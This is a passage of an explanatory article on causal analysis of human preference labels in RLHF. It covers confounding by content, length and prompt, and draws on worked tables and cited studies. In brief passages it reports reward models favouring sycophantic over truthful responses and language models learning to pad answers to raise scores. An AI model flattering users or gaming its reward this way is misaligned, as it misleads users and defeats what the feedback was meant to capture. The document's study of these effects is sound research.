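# Causal graphs of how human preference labels for language model responses are generated

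## How preference labels are collected and how to read a causal graph

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt a person chose. Language model developers collect many of these labels and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey it from a statistician's point of view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

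Many things can affect a rater's choice between two responses, including the responses' accuracy, length and formatting, and the rater's expertise and tiredness. The reward model's training data don't record these influences separately; each comparison contains only the two texts and which one the rater preferred. A causal graph is a diagram in which nodes represent variables, arrows represent direct causal influences, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. To draw one, a researcher has to state which influences on the label they believe in, and can then work out what the data can reveal about each. Those conclusions depend on whether the graph is right, and *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) emphasizes the assumptions behind every causal claim.

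### One comparison from start to finish

Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which is correct. It is also longer, at more than thirty words against two, uses full sentences, and has a cautious, polite tone. We can't tell from this one label which of these differences led the rater to prefer it.

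Someone has to write a prompt before anyone can give a label like that. On an arena, a website where members of the public compare models, the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, where users type whatever they like and fewer than 6% of queries come from the site's own suggestions. Commissioned datasets get their prompts differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of about 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two existing collections of chatbot conversations and gave them to hired annotators.

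The next step is to generate two responses. In the setup that *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls canonical, both are independent random draws from the model in training. Wang and colleagues instead used 17 models and always took the two responses from different ones. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that 72% of the decisive votes on compar:IA compare a random pair of models, 19% a pair that the user picked, and 8% a large model deliberately matched against a small one. Two draws from one model differ by chance, whereas responses from different models reflect the differences between those models, which may well include both their knowledge and how often they use headings.

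Researchers then remove some of the pairs. Wang and colleagues filtered out unsafe material before annotation. The compar:IA team removes a whole conversation when an automated check finds personal data in it, which excludes about 5% of conversations. Researchers remove more pairs after the vote. *What Wins a Vote?* leaves out ties and turns without a vote. Wang and colleagues discarded a pair if any annotator had called both responses invalid, or if the three annotators who agreed most closely were still more than two points apart on the scale.

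An interface shows the two responses in each surviving pair in some order, usually side by side. Under the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the positions are randomised separately for each pair. Without randomisation, a preference for one position is hard to interpret. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a difference of 5.1% in favour of the second response and offers two explanations. The later response may make a stronger impression, or stronger models may have appeared second more often.

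Last, the annotator chooses. Some projects force a choice between the two responses, and others offer a graded scale. Either way, the answer is noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to judge the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which is a small sample, while random choices would have matched about 50% of the time. It therefore makes sense to treat the label as random and ask what determines the probability of each answer.

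### From choices to scores

The standard answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r(x, y)*, and that the probability of choosing one response over another is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

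Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With *w* for the winner and *l* for the loser of each of *n* comparisons, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{w}) - r_\theta(x_i, y_i^{l})\big)$$

A comparison the model gets right by two points adds 0.13 to the sum, and one it gets wrong by two points adds 2.13. Liu and colleagues point out that if the score is a weighted sum of text features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

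The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, even if the constant differs between prompts. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether a good answer to an easy question deserves more reward than a good answer to a hard one. In the causal graph, a prompt that raises both rewards equally does not affect the label, and neither does a generous annotator who likes everything. Prompt and annotator can affect the label only by changing how much a given difference between the responses counts. The effect of screen position does not cancel, because it favours one of the two responses.

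*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, and annotators have no effects of their own. Real choices often break these assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the training loss still has a minimum when the assumptions fail. The minimum is at the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has a theorem to the same effect. If no Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, the best-fitting reward therefore depends on which responses the sampling procedure produced, even when the raters' tastes stay the same.

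Pukdee and colleagues have another result that bears directly on causation. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning and the losing response are statistically independent of each other. Then the Bradley-Terry model holds, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where the numerator is how common the response is among winners and the denominator how common it is among losers. Whatever turns up more often among winners earns reward. Why it turns up more often appears nowhere in the formula, and that is the gap a causal graph has to fill.

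### The base graph

Content is what a response says, including its correctness, completeness and relevance to the prompt. Style is how a response is written, such as its length, its tone or its use of bold text or lists. Since the label depends on how the two responses compare, the content and style nodes each describe the pair, such as which response is more accurate or longer, and by how much. The selection node records whether the pair ends up in the training data.

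1. Prompt → content. The question determines what there is to say and how hard it is to get right.
2. Prompt → style. A request for a recipe tends to bring out a numbered list, and a request for a condolence letter does not.
3. Generating model → content and style. Models differ in what they know and in how they write.
4. Content → style. A complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one.
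5. Content → label. Raters prefer answers that are right and to the point.
6. Style → label. Raters like or dislike length, formatting or tone for its own sake.
7. Prompt → label. The same contrast between two responses can count for more under one prompt than under another.
8. Annotator → label. Expertise and taste belong here, and so does the rater's momentary state, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats as a possible source of systematic distortion.
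9. Annotator → prompt. This arrow exists where raters write their own prompts, as on compar:IA.
10. Order and interface → label. Position on the screen or the form of the scale tips the choice.
11. Prompt, content and style → selection. Safety filters and similar rules act on the text.
12. Annotator and label → selection. Projects drop ties, disagreements and careless raters.

Omitting an arrow assumes there is no direct effect, which is a stronger claim than including one, since an included arrow's effect may be tiny. For example, the list has no arrow into order, which is justified because the responses are placed at random. In a dataset where responses from stronger models tended to appear second, the omission would be a mistake, and the effect of arrow 10 would be mixed with the effect of content.

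### Open and closed paths

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Open paths transmit statistical association, and the role of the variables in the middle determines whether a path is open. On the path prompt → content → label, content is a mediator, a variable through which one variable affects another. On style ← content → label, content is a confounder, a common cause that makes style and label correlate even if arrow 6 does not exist. Both paths are open, and holding content fixed closes them.

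A collider is a common effect of two variables, such as selection in the path style → selection ← label. The path is closed until an analyst holds the collider fixed. Restricting a sample by the collider counts as holding it fixed, as *Biased Exposure–Health Effect Estimates from Selection in Cohort Studies* explains for medical research. Reward models train only on the pairs that were selected, so the path is open by default in preference data.

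The test called d-separation follows from these rules. A set of variables d-separates two others if it closes every path between them, meaning that each path contains either a mediator or confounder in the set, or a collider such that neither it nor anything it causes is in the set. The two variables are then independent, given the set, in every distribution that the graph can represent. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies the definition to reward models.

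In the base graph, leaving selection aside, isolating arrow 6 requires closing every other path between style and label. Holding content fixed closes style ← content → label and the route through the generating model. Holding the prompt fixed closes the two that remain, style ← prompt → label and style ← prompt ← annotator → label. Holding both fixed is therefore enough, and the analyst needs no information about the annotator. This is hard to do in practice because the dataset includes the prompt but has no column for content.

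### Observing and intervening

In an invented example, raters compare 1,000 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair differ in both accuracy and length. Raters choose the more accurate one four times out of five and ignore length. The models' longer responses tend to be more accurate, so in 800 pairs the more accurate response is also the longer one.

| The first response is | Pairs | Rater chose the first response |
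|---|---|---|
| more accurate and longer | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| more accurate and shorter | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| less accurate and longer | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| less accurate and shorter | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Across all levels of accuracy, the first response won 68% of the pairs in which it was longer (340 of 500) and 32% of those in which it was shorter (160 of 500). A reward model that only counted words would therefore predict the winner 68% of the time. Accuracy is the confounder, and the association between length and winning disappears when accuracy is held fixed.

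Now suppose that somebody pads the first response in all 1,000 pairs until it is the longer one, and changes nothing else. It is still the more accurate response in 500 pairs, of which it wins 400, and the less accurate one in the other 500, of which it wins 100. Its win rate is 50%. In the usual notation, P(chosen | longer) is 68% and P(chosen | do(longer)) is 50%. The first figure comes from watching and the second from acting. On the graph, as *Causality, mediation and time* describes it, an intervention removes the arrows that point into the variable and leaves the rest of the system alone. (A reward model whose score would not move at all under such padding has a property called counterfactual invariance.)

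Training a language model against the scores is more like the padding than the watching, because it changes the text in whatever way raises the score, and adding words is easier than making the text correct. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) makes the general point that the average response among people who happened to read a text can differ from the average if everyone had been given it. Developers want to raise the second average.

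### When observed choices reveal causal effects

Observation without intervention is sometimes enough to estimate a causal effect. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives three conditions for this: consistency, exchangeability and positivity. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) restate them for preference labels in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They write *L(x; y, y′)* for the choice that a given rater would make if shown prompt *x* with responses *y* and *y′*. Each rater has a potential choice for every conceivable pair, but the dataset contains only one or a few of them.

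Consistency requires the recorded label to be the potential choice for the pair that the rater actually saw. This assumption can fail when a "pair" has hidden versions. For example, if position sways raters, the same two responses in the opposite order are a different treatment. The notation also assumes no spillover, where a run of bad responses changes how the rater judges the next pair.

The second condition is the absence of unmeasured confounding: which pair a rater receives must be independent of how that rater would choose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this condition concerns who scores the texts, not what they contain. Letting raters write their own prompts can violate it, because people who ask medical questions may also judge medical answers differently. Randomly assigning texts to raters satisfies it, so Lin and colleagues regard crowdsourced datasets as randomised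 experiments. But such an experiment identifies only the effect of a whole text, and length and accuracy are still correlated within the texts. The table above could have come from perfectly random assignment, and someone could still have attributed the 68% win rate to length.

Overlap, also called positivity, requires every relevant combination of prompt, responses and annotator to have some chance of occurring in the data. When all three conditions hold, the observed choice rate for a pair of responses equals the causal choice rate, and the difference between the two responses' rewards is the log-odds of that rate.

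Overlap is unachievable for whole texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, while HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons. Lin and colleagues require only that the randomised data could have contained any text the finished model might write, and they think this requirement is unlikely to cause problems in practice. That seems right as a claim about probabilities being above zero, but it helps little with a finite sample, in which almost every text occurs once or never.

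A second problem would remain even with unlimited data. Isolating the effect of style requires holding content fixed, but adjusting for the entire text fails because the text determines its own style. Gui and Veitch (2022) show this in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, using polite and rude emails. Given the full text, the probability that an email is polite is either 0 or 1, so there is no overlap: no polite email has the same words as a rude one. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that coarser descriptions of the text do not solve the problem. A rich numerical representation predicts the style attribute perfectly, which eliminates overlap, while a poor one misses part of the content and leaves confounding. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017)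 derives the same trade-off for any study that adjusts for a large number of variables.

To address this problem, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a short list of features, such as the task type, factual correctness and length, captures everything about the texts that affects the reward. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of these features, and a rater's choice between two new texts can be predicted from choices between pairs with the same features. This is a strong assumption, because no complete list of features exists and omitting one biases the estimates for the others.

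Data can also contain some overlap among attributes, but too little. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the labels themselves from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, so the true causes were known. Then they varied the correlation between the two attributes in the training data. As it rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation as in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on examples with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Correlation in the training data does not explain the whole gap between the two accuracies, since some of it exists even at zero, but the gap doubles over the range. The accuracies were 67.8% and 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6, which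 is close to the 0.63 found in UltraFeedback as a whole.

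## When style affects the label and when it only accompanies quality

The raters in the invented example ignored length, yet the longer response won 68% of the time. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons in a real dataset. Three causal structures, including the one in the example, could each produce this figure, and a developer should treat them differently.

Better writers, whether people or language models, may also write longer answers. If their answers win because they are more accurate, and raters would have liked them just as much at half the length, the association between length and label runs along the path length ← writer → content → label.

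Raters may also simply like long answers, which is a direct arrow from length to label in the causal graph. Length can look like effort, and a tired rater may count it in a response's favour without reading to the end.

Alternatively, length may affect the label by making room for content. A writer with 300 words can include an exception and a worked example that would not fit into 100, and raters value these additions. Content then mediates the effect of length (length → content → label). The arrow from length to content can coexist with arrow 4 of the base graph, which runs the other way, from content to style, if we distinguish the space a writer has from the final word count. The space affects the content, and the content affects the word count.

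### Two experiments that tell the structures apart

In one experiment, researchers pad a response with words that add no information, and raters choose between the padded version and the original. In the other, researchers ask one writer for both a short and a long answer to the same prompt, and raters choose between the two.

| How often the longer text wins | Better writers write more | Raters like length | Length makes room for content |
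|---|---|---|---|
| In the collected data | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Against its own unpadded original | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Against a short answer by the same writer | 50% | 70% | 70% |

Padding a response changes only its length, so it makes raters prefer the response only if they like length itself. Asking for a longer answer before the writer starts can also add content. But the request doesn't improve the writer's skill, so it has no effect if raters prefer longer responses only because better writers tend to write them.

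An ordinary preference dataset contains only the top row, which is the same in every column. More data would make the 70% more precise without favouring any of the explanations. Recording the quality of the content would help somewhat. If raters like length, the longer of two equally good responses still wins more often than not, whereas under the other two structures it wins half the time. But those two would still look alike, because content accounts for the whole association in both. To separate them, an analyst also has to know who wrote each response and compare long and short answers by the same writer. (*RRM* contains a formal proof of indistinguishability for reward models.)

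Real data probably mix all three. If their contributions are additive, the two experiments also show how large each one is. For example, if padded copies win 55% of the time, requested long answers win 62%, and longer responses in the collected data win 70%, then the taste for length contributes 5 points, the extra content 7, and the differences between writers 8.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the request experiment with practising lawyers. A language model wrote legal documents under instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate, and the excellent versions were almost always longer. The researchers then had the same model rewrite the weaker version of a pair under the same instructions plus a word target, which made it longer than the excellent version by about as much as it had been shorter. Twelve lawyers who had judged the original pairs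 made 300 new judgments. The excellent version's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If length had only accompanied quality, the excellent version should have stayed near 70%. Yang and colleagues split the result with a simple model, in which *Q* is the advantage from quality and *L* the advantage from being longer:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

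Solving for the two unknowns gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The 95% interval for *L* is wide, from 5.7 to 20.5 points, and the estimate assumes that the rewriting changed only the contribution of length. Yang and colleagues do not call the 13.3 points a bias, because the longer rewrites may contain more useful analysis. Padding the same documents would have helped to separate the effect of length itself from that of any added analysis.

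Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, held length fixed and varied content. They started from short human descriptions of photographs, such as one of three girls playing a video game together. A language model wrote two longer versions of each. One added no information, and the other combined details from five human descriptions, in this case that the girls were sitting next to each other and using a Nintendo Wii. Thirty participants chose which description they would rather receive if they could not see the photograph. At matched length, they preferred the one with more detail.

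This is good evidence that people value the content of the extra words. It is weaker evidence that they don't care about length, because the instructions warned them that a long description can contain less information than a short one. Kapur and colleagues added the warning because raters often use length as a shortcut.

There is also evidence that length by itself persuades people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments that varied the length of a language model's explanation for its answer. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The participants reported their confidence rather than choosing between two responses, so the result applies to preference labels only by analogy.

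*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison to test language models as judges. One set of pairs compares a response with a version expanded mostly with filler, and the other compares a complete response with a truncated one. A judge that selects only for length picks the longer text in both sets, while one that selects for quality picks the complete response but has no preference about the filler or a slight one against it. Anthropic's Claude came closest to the second pattern, with a slight preference against filler and an accuracy of 0.96 on the truncated pairs. The same design would work with human raters.

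### Spurious correlation and unwanted influence

A spurious correlation is an association between a style attribute and the label in which the attribute does not cause the label. If the 70% arises only because better writers write more, it is spurious in this sense. Padding a response or asking for a longer one would then not improve its chances of being preferred, and a reward model that gives points for length would misrepresent the raters' preferences.

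If raters like length, then length causally influences their labels. Padded responses win 70% of the time in this case, and a reward model that scores them higher predicts human choices correctly. The developer may still not want length to have this influence, since a language model trained on these scores would learn to pad.

The two problems need different remedies. If length only accompanies quality, data with more long answers by poor writers and more short answers by good ones would gradually correct the spurious correlation. If raters like length itself, the same data would only teach the reward model more precisely how much they like it. To remove an unwanted influence, a developer has to deliberately depart from the labels or change how raters judge.

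Removing the influence of length does harm when length makes room for content. In this case, the space a writer has affects the label by allowing content that the developer wants. Someone could still argue that word count itself is spurious, since padding does not improve the response. But a reward model that generally scores short and long answers the same will also give too low a score to content that takes space to express.

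*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports two attempts to remove the influence of length on reward. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other trained the reward model to represent length separately from quality. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites similar reports of overcorrection. It also cites work arguing that long responses appeal partly because of the information in them, and that this appeal is not well described as a mere spurious correlation.

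The same distinction exists outside preference data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Positive reviews may get more votes because enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews, and readers find the detail helpful. Enthusiasm then leads to votes through the added detail. Positive reviews may also get more votes because books attract positive reviews and book buyers click "helpful" more often. In that case the type of product is a confounder, and making a review's tone more positive would not get it more votes.

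### Whether a taste for length is a bias

Veitch and colleagues use the word "spurious" more loosely than the strict sense above. They use it for a dependence that an analyst thinks should not matter, and they say each analyst has to judge this for the application at hand. This applies to raters who like length. The label records that a person preferred the longer text and does not mark the choice as a mistake. People are as entitled to like long answers as polite ones. On this view, a developer who calls the preference a bias is replacing the raters' taste with another.

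Termignon and colleagues' experience with the French arena gives this view some support. They write that the influence of style is hard to separate from genuine user preference, and that many such effects come from tendencies in human judgment rather than annotation errors. They still call these effects biases, and they hope that open data will help others filter them out.

Developers collect labels as evidence about something else, and once they state what that is, whether length distorts the evidence becomes largely a question of fact. For example, they might want to know raters' considered judgment, meaning what raters would choose after reading both responses carefully and knowing which sentences only repeat earlier ones. An experimenter could test this by marking the repeated sentences and asking raters to choose again. If a rater's preference disappears, the original choice was a mistake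 by the rater's own standards. The warning that Kapur and colleagues gave their participants works a little like this.

Another possible target is usefulness. An explanation that raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike does not help a reader decide whether to trust an answer. In medicine, the target can be patient safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the responses preferred in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. If the target is safety, the raters' preference for length is a bias, even if it is sincere.

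A target can also specify which effects of length are acceptable. *One Bias After Another* requires only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so a reward model can still prefer a long correct answer to a short wrong one. The experiments use grade-school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be a single number or several hundred words long.

This reply seems right, although choosing the target still requires a value judgment. A person who reads for pleasure may reasonably want something different from a person who needs to know a dosage. But people can dispute and test a written target, which is much harder to do with a developer's private sense that answers have become too long.

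The target also has to be fairly concrete. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed a sample of 1,396 participants from the PRISM dataset, who had said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and helpfulness before they rated any responses. Of the twelve text features analysed, length had the strongest association with the ratings, though the survey had never asked about it. Participants' relative priorities did not predict how much weight they gave length in their ratings, but their written comments did. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

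A user who asks for "factual and informative" answers has not specified a length, as one who says "keep it short" has. Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for a longer or more detailed answer from 24% of participants, and at least one for a shorter answer from 7%. Some of the preference for length therefore seems to persist when people reflect on what they want. But a request for more detail is arguably a request for content, so these comments do not fully separate the two explanations either.

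### Flattery and confident tone

The same questions apply to other style attributes, such as agreement with the user. A response that agrees may win because users are often right, so that agreement accompanies accuracy, or because people enjoy agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites findings that matching the user's beliefs is among the most predictive features of human preference and that a preference model favoured sycophantic responses over truthful ones.

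A preference model could reward agreement with the user, even when the user is wrong, for either of two reasons. Agreement may have merely accompanied accuracy in the training data, and the model learned to reward it anyway. Or raters may like agreement for its own sake, in which case it does affect their labels. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by holding accuracy fixed and showing raters responses that differ only in whether they side with the user.

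Hardly anyone argues that a preference for flattery should be respected, because people usually wouldn't endorse it on reflection. Someone who found out that a response had praised their business plan only to please them would usually withdraw their preference for it. But a reward model that penalised all warmth as flattery would go too far, because a friendly opening may help a reader accept a correction.

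Confident tone is harder to classify. Writers who know the answer tend to sound sure of it, so knowledge is a common cause of both tone and accuracy, but tone also affects readers directly. In the experiments on explanations, participants were less confident in an answer when the explanation included "I am not sure" than when it included "I am somewhat sure", and they were more confident still when the wording was surer. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

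Unlike padding, an expression of doubt can be part of the content as well as the style, because an honest "I am not sure" gives the reader a reason to check the answer. A reward model that ignored such wording would not reward a language model for expressing doubt when it should. It would be better to train the language model to match its wording to how likely its answer is to be correct, but that requires information about correctness, which a preference label does not contain.

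### When two attributes nearly coincide

Even a developer who knows exactly which attributes should count needs data in which those attributes vary separately. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give completeness and conciseness as an example, since few responses have both. In *JudgmentBench*, an extreme case, the longer legal document was also the one the researchers intended to be better in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Only about eleven of the 1,530 comparisons did not follow this pattern, far too few to estimate the separate effects of length and intended quality. Yang and colleagues had to create the missing combination by rewriting.

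Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's UltraFeedback experiment used less extreme correlations. Truthfulness and instruction-following are both desirable and both cause the label, so the reward model only has to learn how much each one counts. The model was trained on 15,000 pairs at each of four correlations between the two attributes, without access to the attribute scores. In the table, the familiar test pairs have the same correlation as the training pairs. In each shifted test pair, one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better.

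| Correlation in training | Training pairs in which the attributes disagree | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The percentages of disagreeing pairs come from the formula 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed attributes. The percentages are approximate for UltraFeedback because its scores run from 0 to 5 and so can't be exactly normally distributed.

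These percentages explain most of the pattern. If one response is better on both attributes, it wins for any positive weights, so the pair gives no information about the weights. Only pairs in which each response is better on one attribute are informative, and at a correlation of 0.9 these make up roughly 2,200 of the 15,000. Accuracy on the shifted pairs is lower even at a correlation of zero, partly because all of them depend on the weights, compared with about half of the familiar pairs.

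A developer who tests a reward model only on held-out pairs from the same dataset would barely notice the problem, because accuracy on those pairs hardly falls. The problem would appear later, when training changed the language model's responses and broke the correlation.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this loss statistical and distinguish it from a failure of identification, in which even unlimited data could not settle the answer. Identification would fail if truthfulness and instruction-following had a correlation of exactly 1, because the two would never favor different responses. At 0.9, they still do in some pairs, and a reward model could learn the right weights from enough of those pairs. But no number of additional records of length and choice would solve the puzzle of the 70%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in one chosen factor,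 which makes sense for both problems.

A model can also give weight to length when length has no effect on the label, even with plentiful data, because quality is hard to measure. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) simulates raters who care only about content. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of the content and the length. A regression on the exact length and a noisy measure of content gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero. This happens because length carries information about engagement, and so about the part of the content that the noisy measure misses. The size of the weight depends on the noise. If engagement, the measurement error and the separate variation in content and length all have a variance of one, the regression gives content a weight of 1.2 and length 0.4, when the true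 weights are 2 and 0. A reward model is in a similar position, since it can register length almost exactly but can only estimate correctness roughly. Fokoué's remedy is to subtract whatever length predicts from both the content measure and the preference, which brings the weight on length close to zero. But a reward built only from the remainder cannot depend on length at all, even if the simulated raters strongly prefer long answers, so the near-zero weight looks like a product of the method rather than an estimate of length's effect.

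## How the prompt shapes both the responses and the preference

A request for a tutorial tends to get a long answer, and it may also put the rater in a generous mood. It's tempting to conclude that the prompt confounds every association between style and preference. But a generous mood raises both rewards equally, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is the sum of a term *g(x)* for the prompt and a term *f(y)* for the response, then

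$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \big[g(x) + f(y_1)\big] - \big[g(x) + f(y_2)\big] = f(y_1) - f(y_2)$$

and the prompt drops out.

The prompt matters when it changes what a given difference between the responses is worth. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think that its effect is rarely just additive, and they illustrate this with conciseness. Answers can be too short or too long for any task, but the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. In a simplified version of their formula, *z* is a response's conciseness, γ is the ideal for the task, and the reward falls with the square of the distance between them:

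$$r(x,y) = -\beta\,(z - \gamma_x)^2, \qquad r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\,(z_1 - z_2)(2\gamma_x - z_1 - z_2)$$

The ideal now multiplies the difference between the responses, so it can't cancel. Suppose β is 0.1 and the ideal conciseness is 8 out of 10 for a summary and 3 for a story. A response with a conciseness of 7 then beats one with a conciseness of 4 in 82% of comparisons for a summary and 18% for a story.

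### Why a pooled preference does not transfer

Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time on how-to questions and 40% of the time on factual lookups. In a dataset with 70% how-to questions and 30% lookups, the longer response wins 68% of comparisons (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%). If users of the finished product ask 20% how-to questions and 80% lookups, it would win 48%, even though the raters' tastes are the same in both cases.

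A reward model that learned only "longer is better" would do worse than a coin toss on the second mix. One that learned a separate rule for each kind of question would do better on both:

| Rule for predicting the winner | Accuracy on the 70/30 mix | Accuracy on the 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|
| Always the longer response | 68% | 48% |
| Longer for how-to questions, shorter for lookups | 74% | 64% |

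Ignoring the prompt lowers the score by only 6 points on data like the training data, which a developer could easily overlook, but by 16 points on the new mix. A mix in which a quarter of the prompts are how-to questions would be even more misleading, because the longer response would win exactly half the time and length would seem not to matter.

The prompt is not a confounder in this example. The 80% and the 40% can both be causal effects, in which case 68% is their correct average for one mix of questions. The average leaves out the interaction between prompt and style. A developer can only see that interaction by estimating the effect for each kind of prompt, as researchers have done for formatting on compar:IA.

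The average depends on how much the paired responses differ in length, as well as on the mix of questions. Two tutorials may differ by 300 words, while two answers to a lookup question differ by 10. A linear regression of the choice on the difference in length weights each pair in proportion to the square of that difference, so one tutorial pair counts as much as 900 lookup pairs. Even if tutorials made up only a fifth of the data, they would get more than 99% of the weight in the estimated value of a word.

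Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found a real association that probably should not transfer to other prompts. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of responses by a few interpretable differences between them, on each of seven preference datasets. In one of them, Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower after adjustment for length. Dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain this, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model that learned a general penalty for the topic would also apply it to questions about sustainability.

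The same study contains some evidence that the prompt matters less than this suggests. Giving the predictor the prompt as well as the responses did not improve its predictions of which response won. Movva and colleagues suspect that responses often reveal the request, for example by restating the budget for a trip. This seems plausible, so a model without the prompt may still be able to infer part of it from the responses. But they had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and they tested the predictor on data similar to its training data, where ignoring the prompt reduces accuracy least.

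### When the prompt is a confounder

The cancellation depends on comparing two responses to the same prompt, but in some datasets each response is scored by itself. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes several of these, including the original HelpSteer, which has ratings on five attributes for four responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Suppose that how-to answers average 400 words and four stars, while lookups average 40 words and three stars. The prompt is then a common cause of length and rating, so across the whole dataset an extra 360 words goes with an extra star, even if length doesn't affect the rating of either kind of answer.

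Comparing scores only within a prompt removes this problem. For example, one conversion of UltraFeedback into preference data took the highest-scoring of four responses to each prompt as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser.

The problem can return when someone tests the finished reward model. *One Bias After Another* points out that earlier corrections for length usually target a statistic pooled over all prompts, so they may not help when the model has to choose among several responses to one prompt. Such a statistic also depends partly on the constant a reward model adds for each prompt, which the preference labels do not determine.

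The prompt can also confound comparisons between paired responses when an analyst pools datasets and adjusts for content. For example, an analyst might pool 500 pairs from a factual dataset with 500 from a creative one, where raters ignore length in both. In the factual dataset, raters choose the more accurate response 80% of the time, and that response is usually longer. In the creative dataset, accuracy doesn't affect the choice and is unrelated to length.

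| Dataset | The more accurate response is | Pairs | It wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | longer | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Factual | shorter | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Creative | longer | 250 | 125 (50%) |
| Creative | shorter | 250 | 125 (50%) |
| Both | longer | 650 | 445 (68%) |
| Both | shorter | 350 | 205 (59%) |

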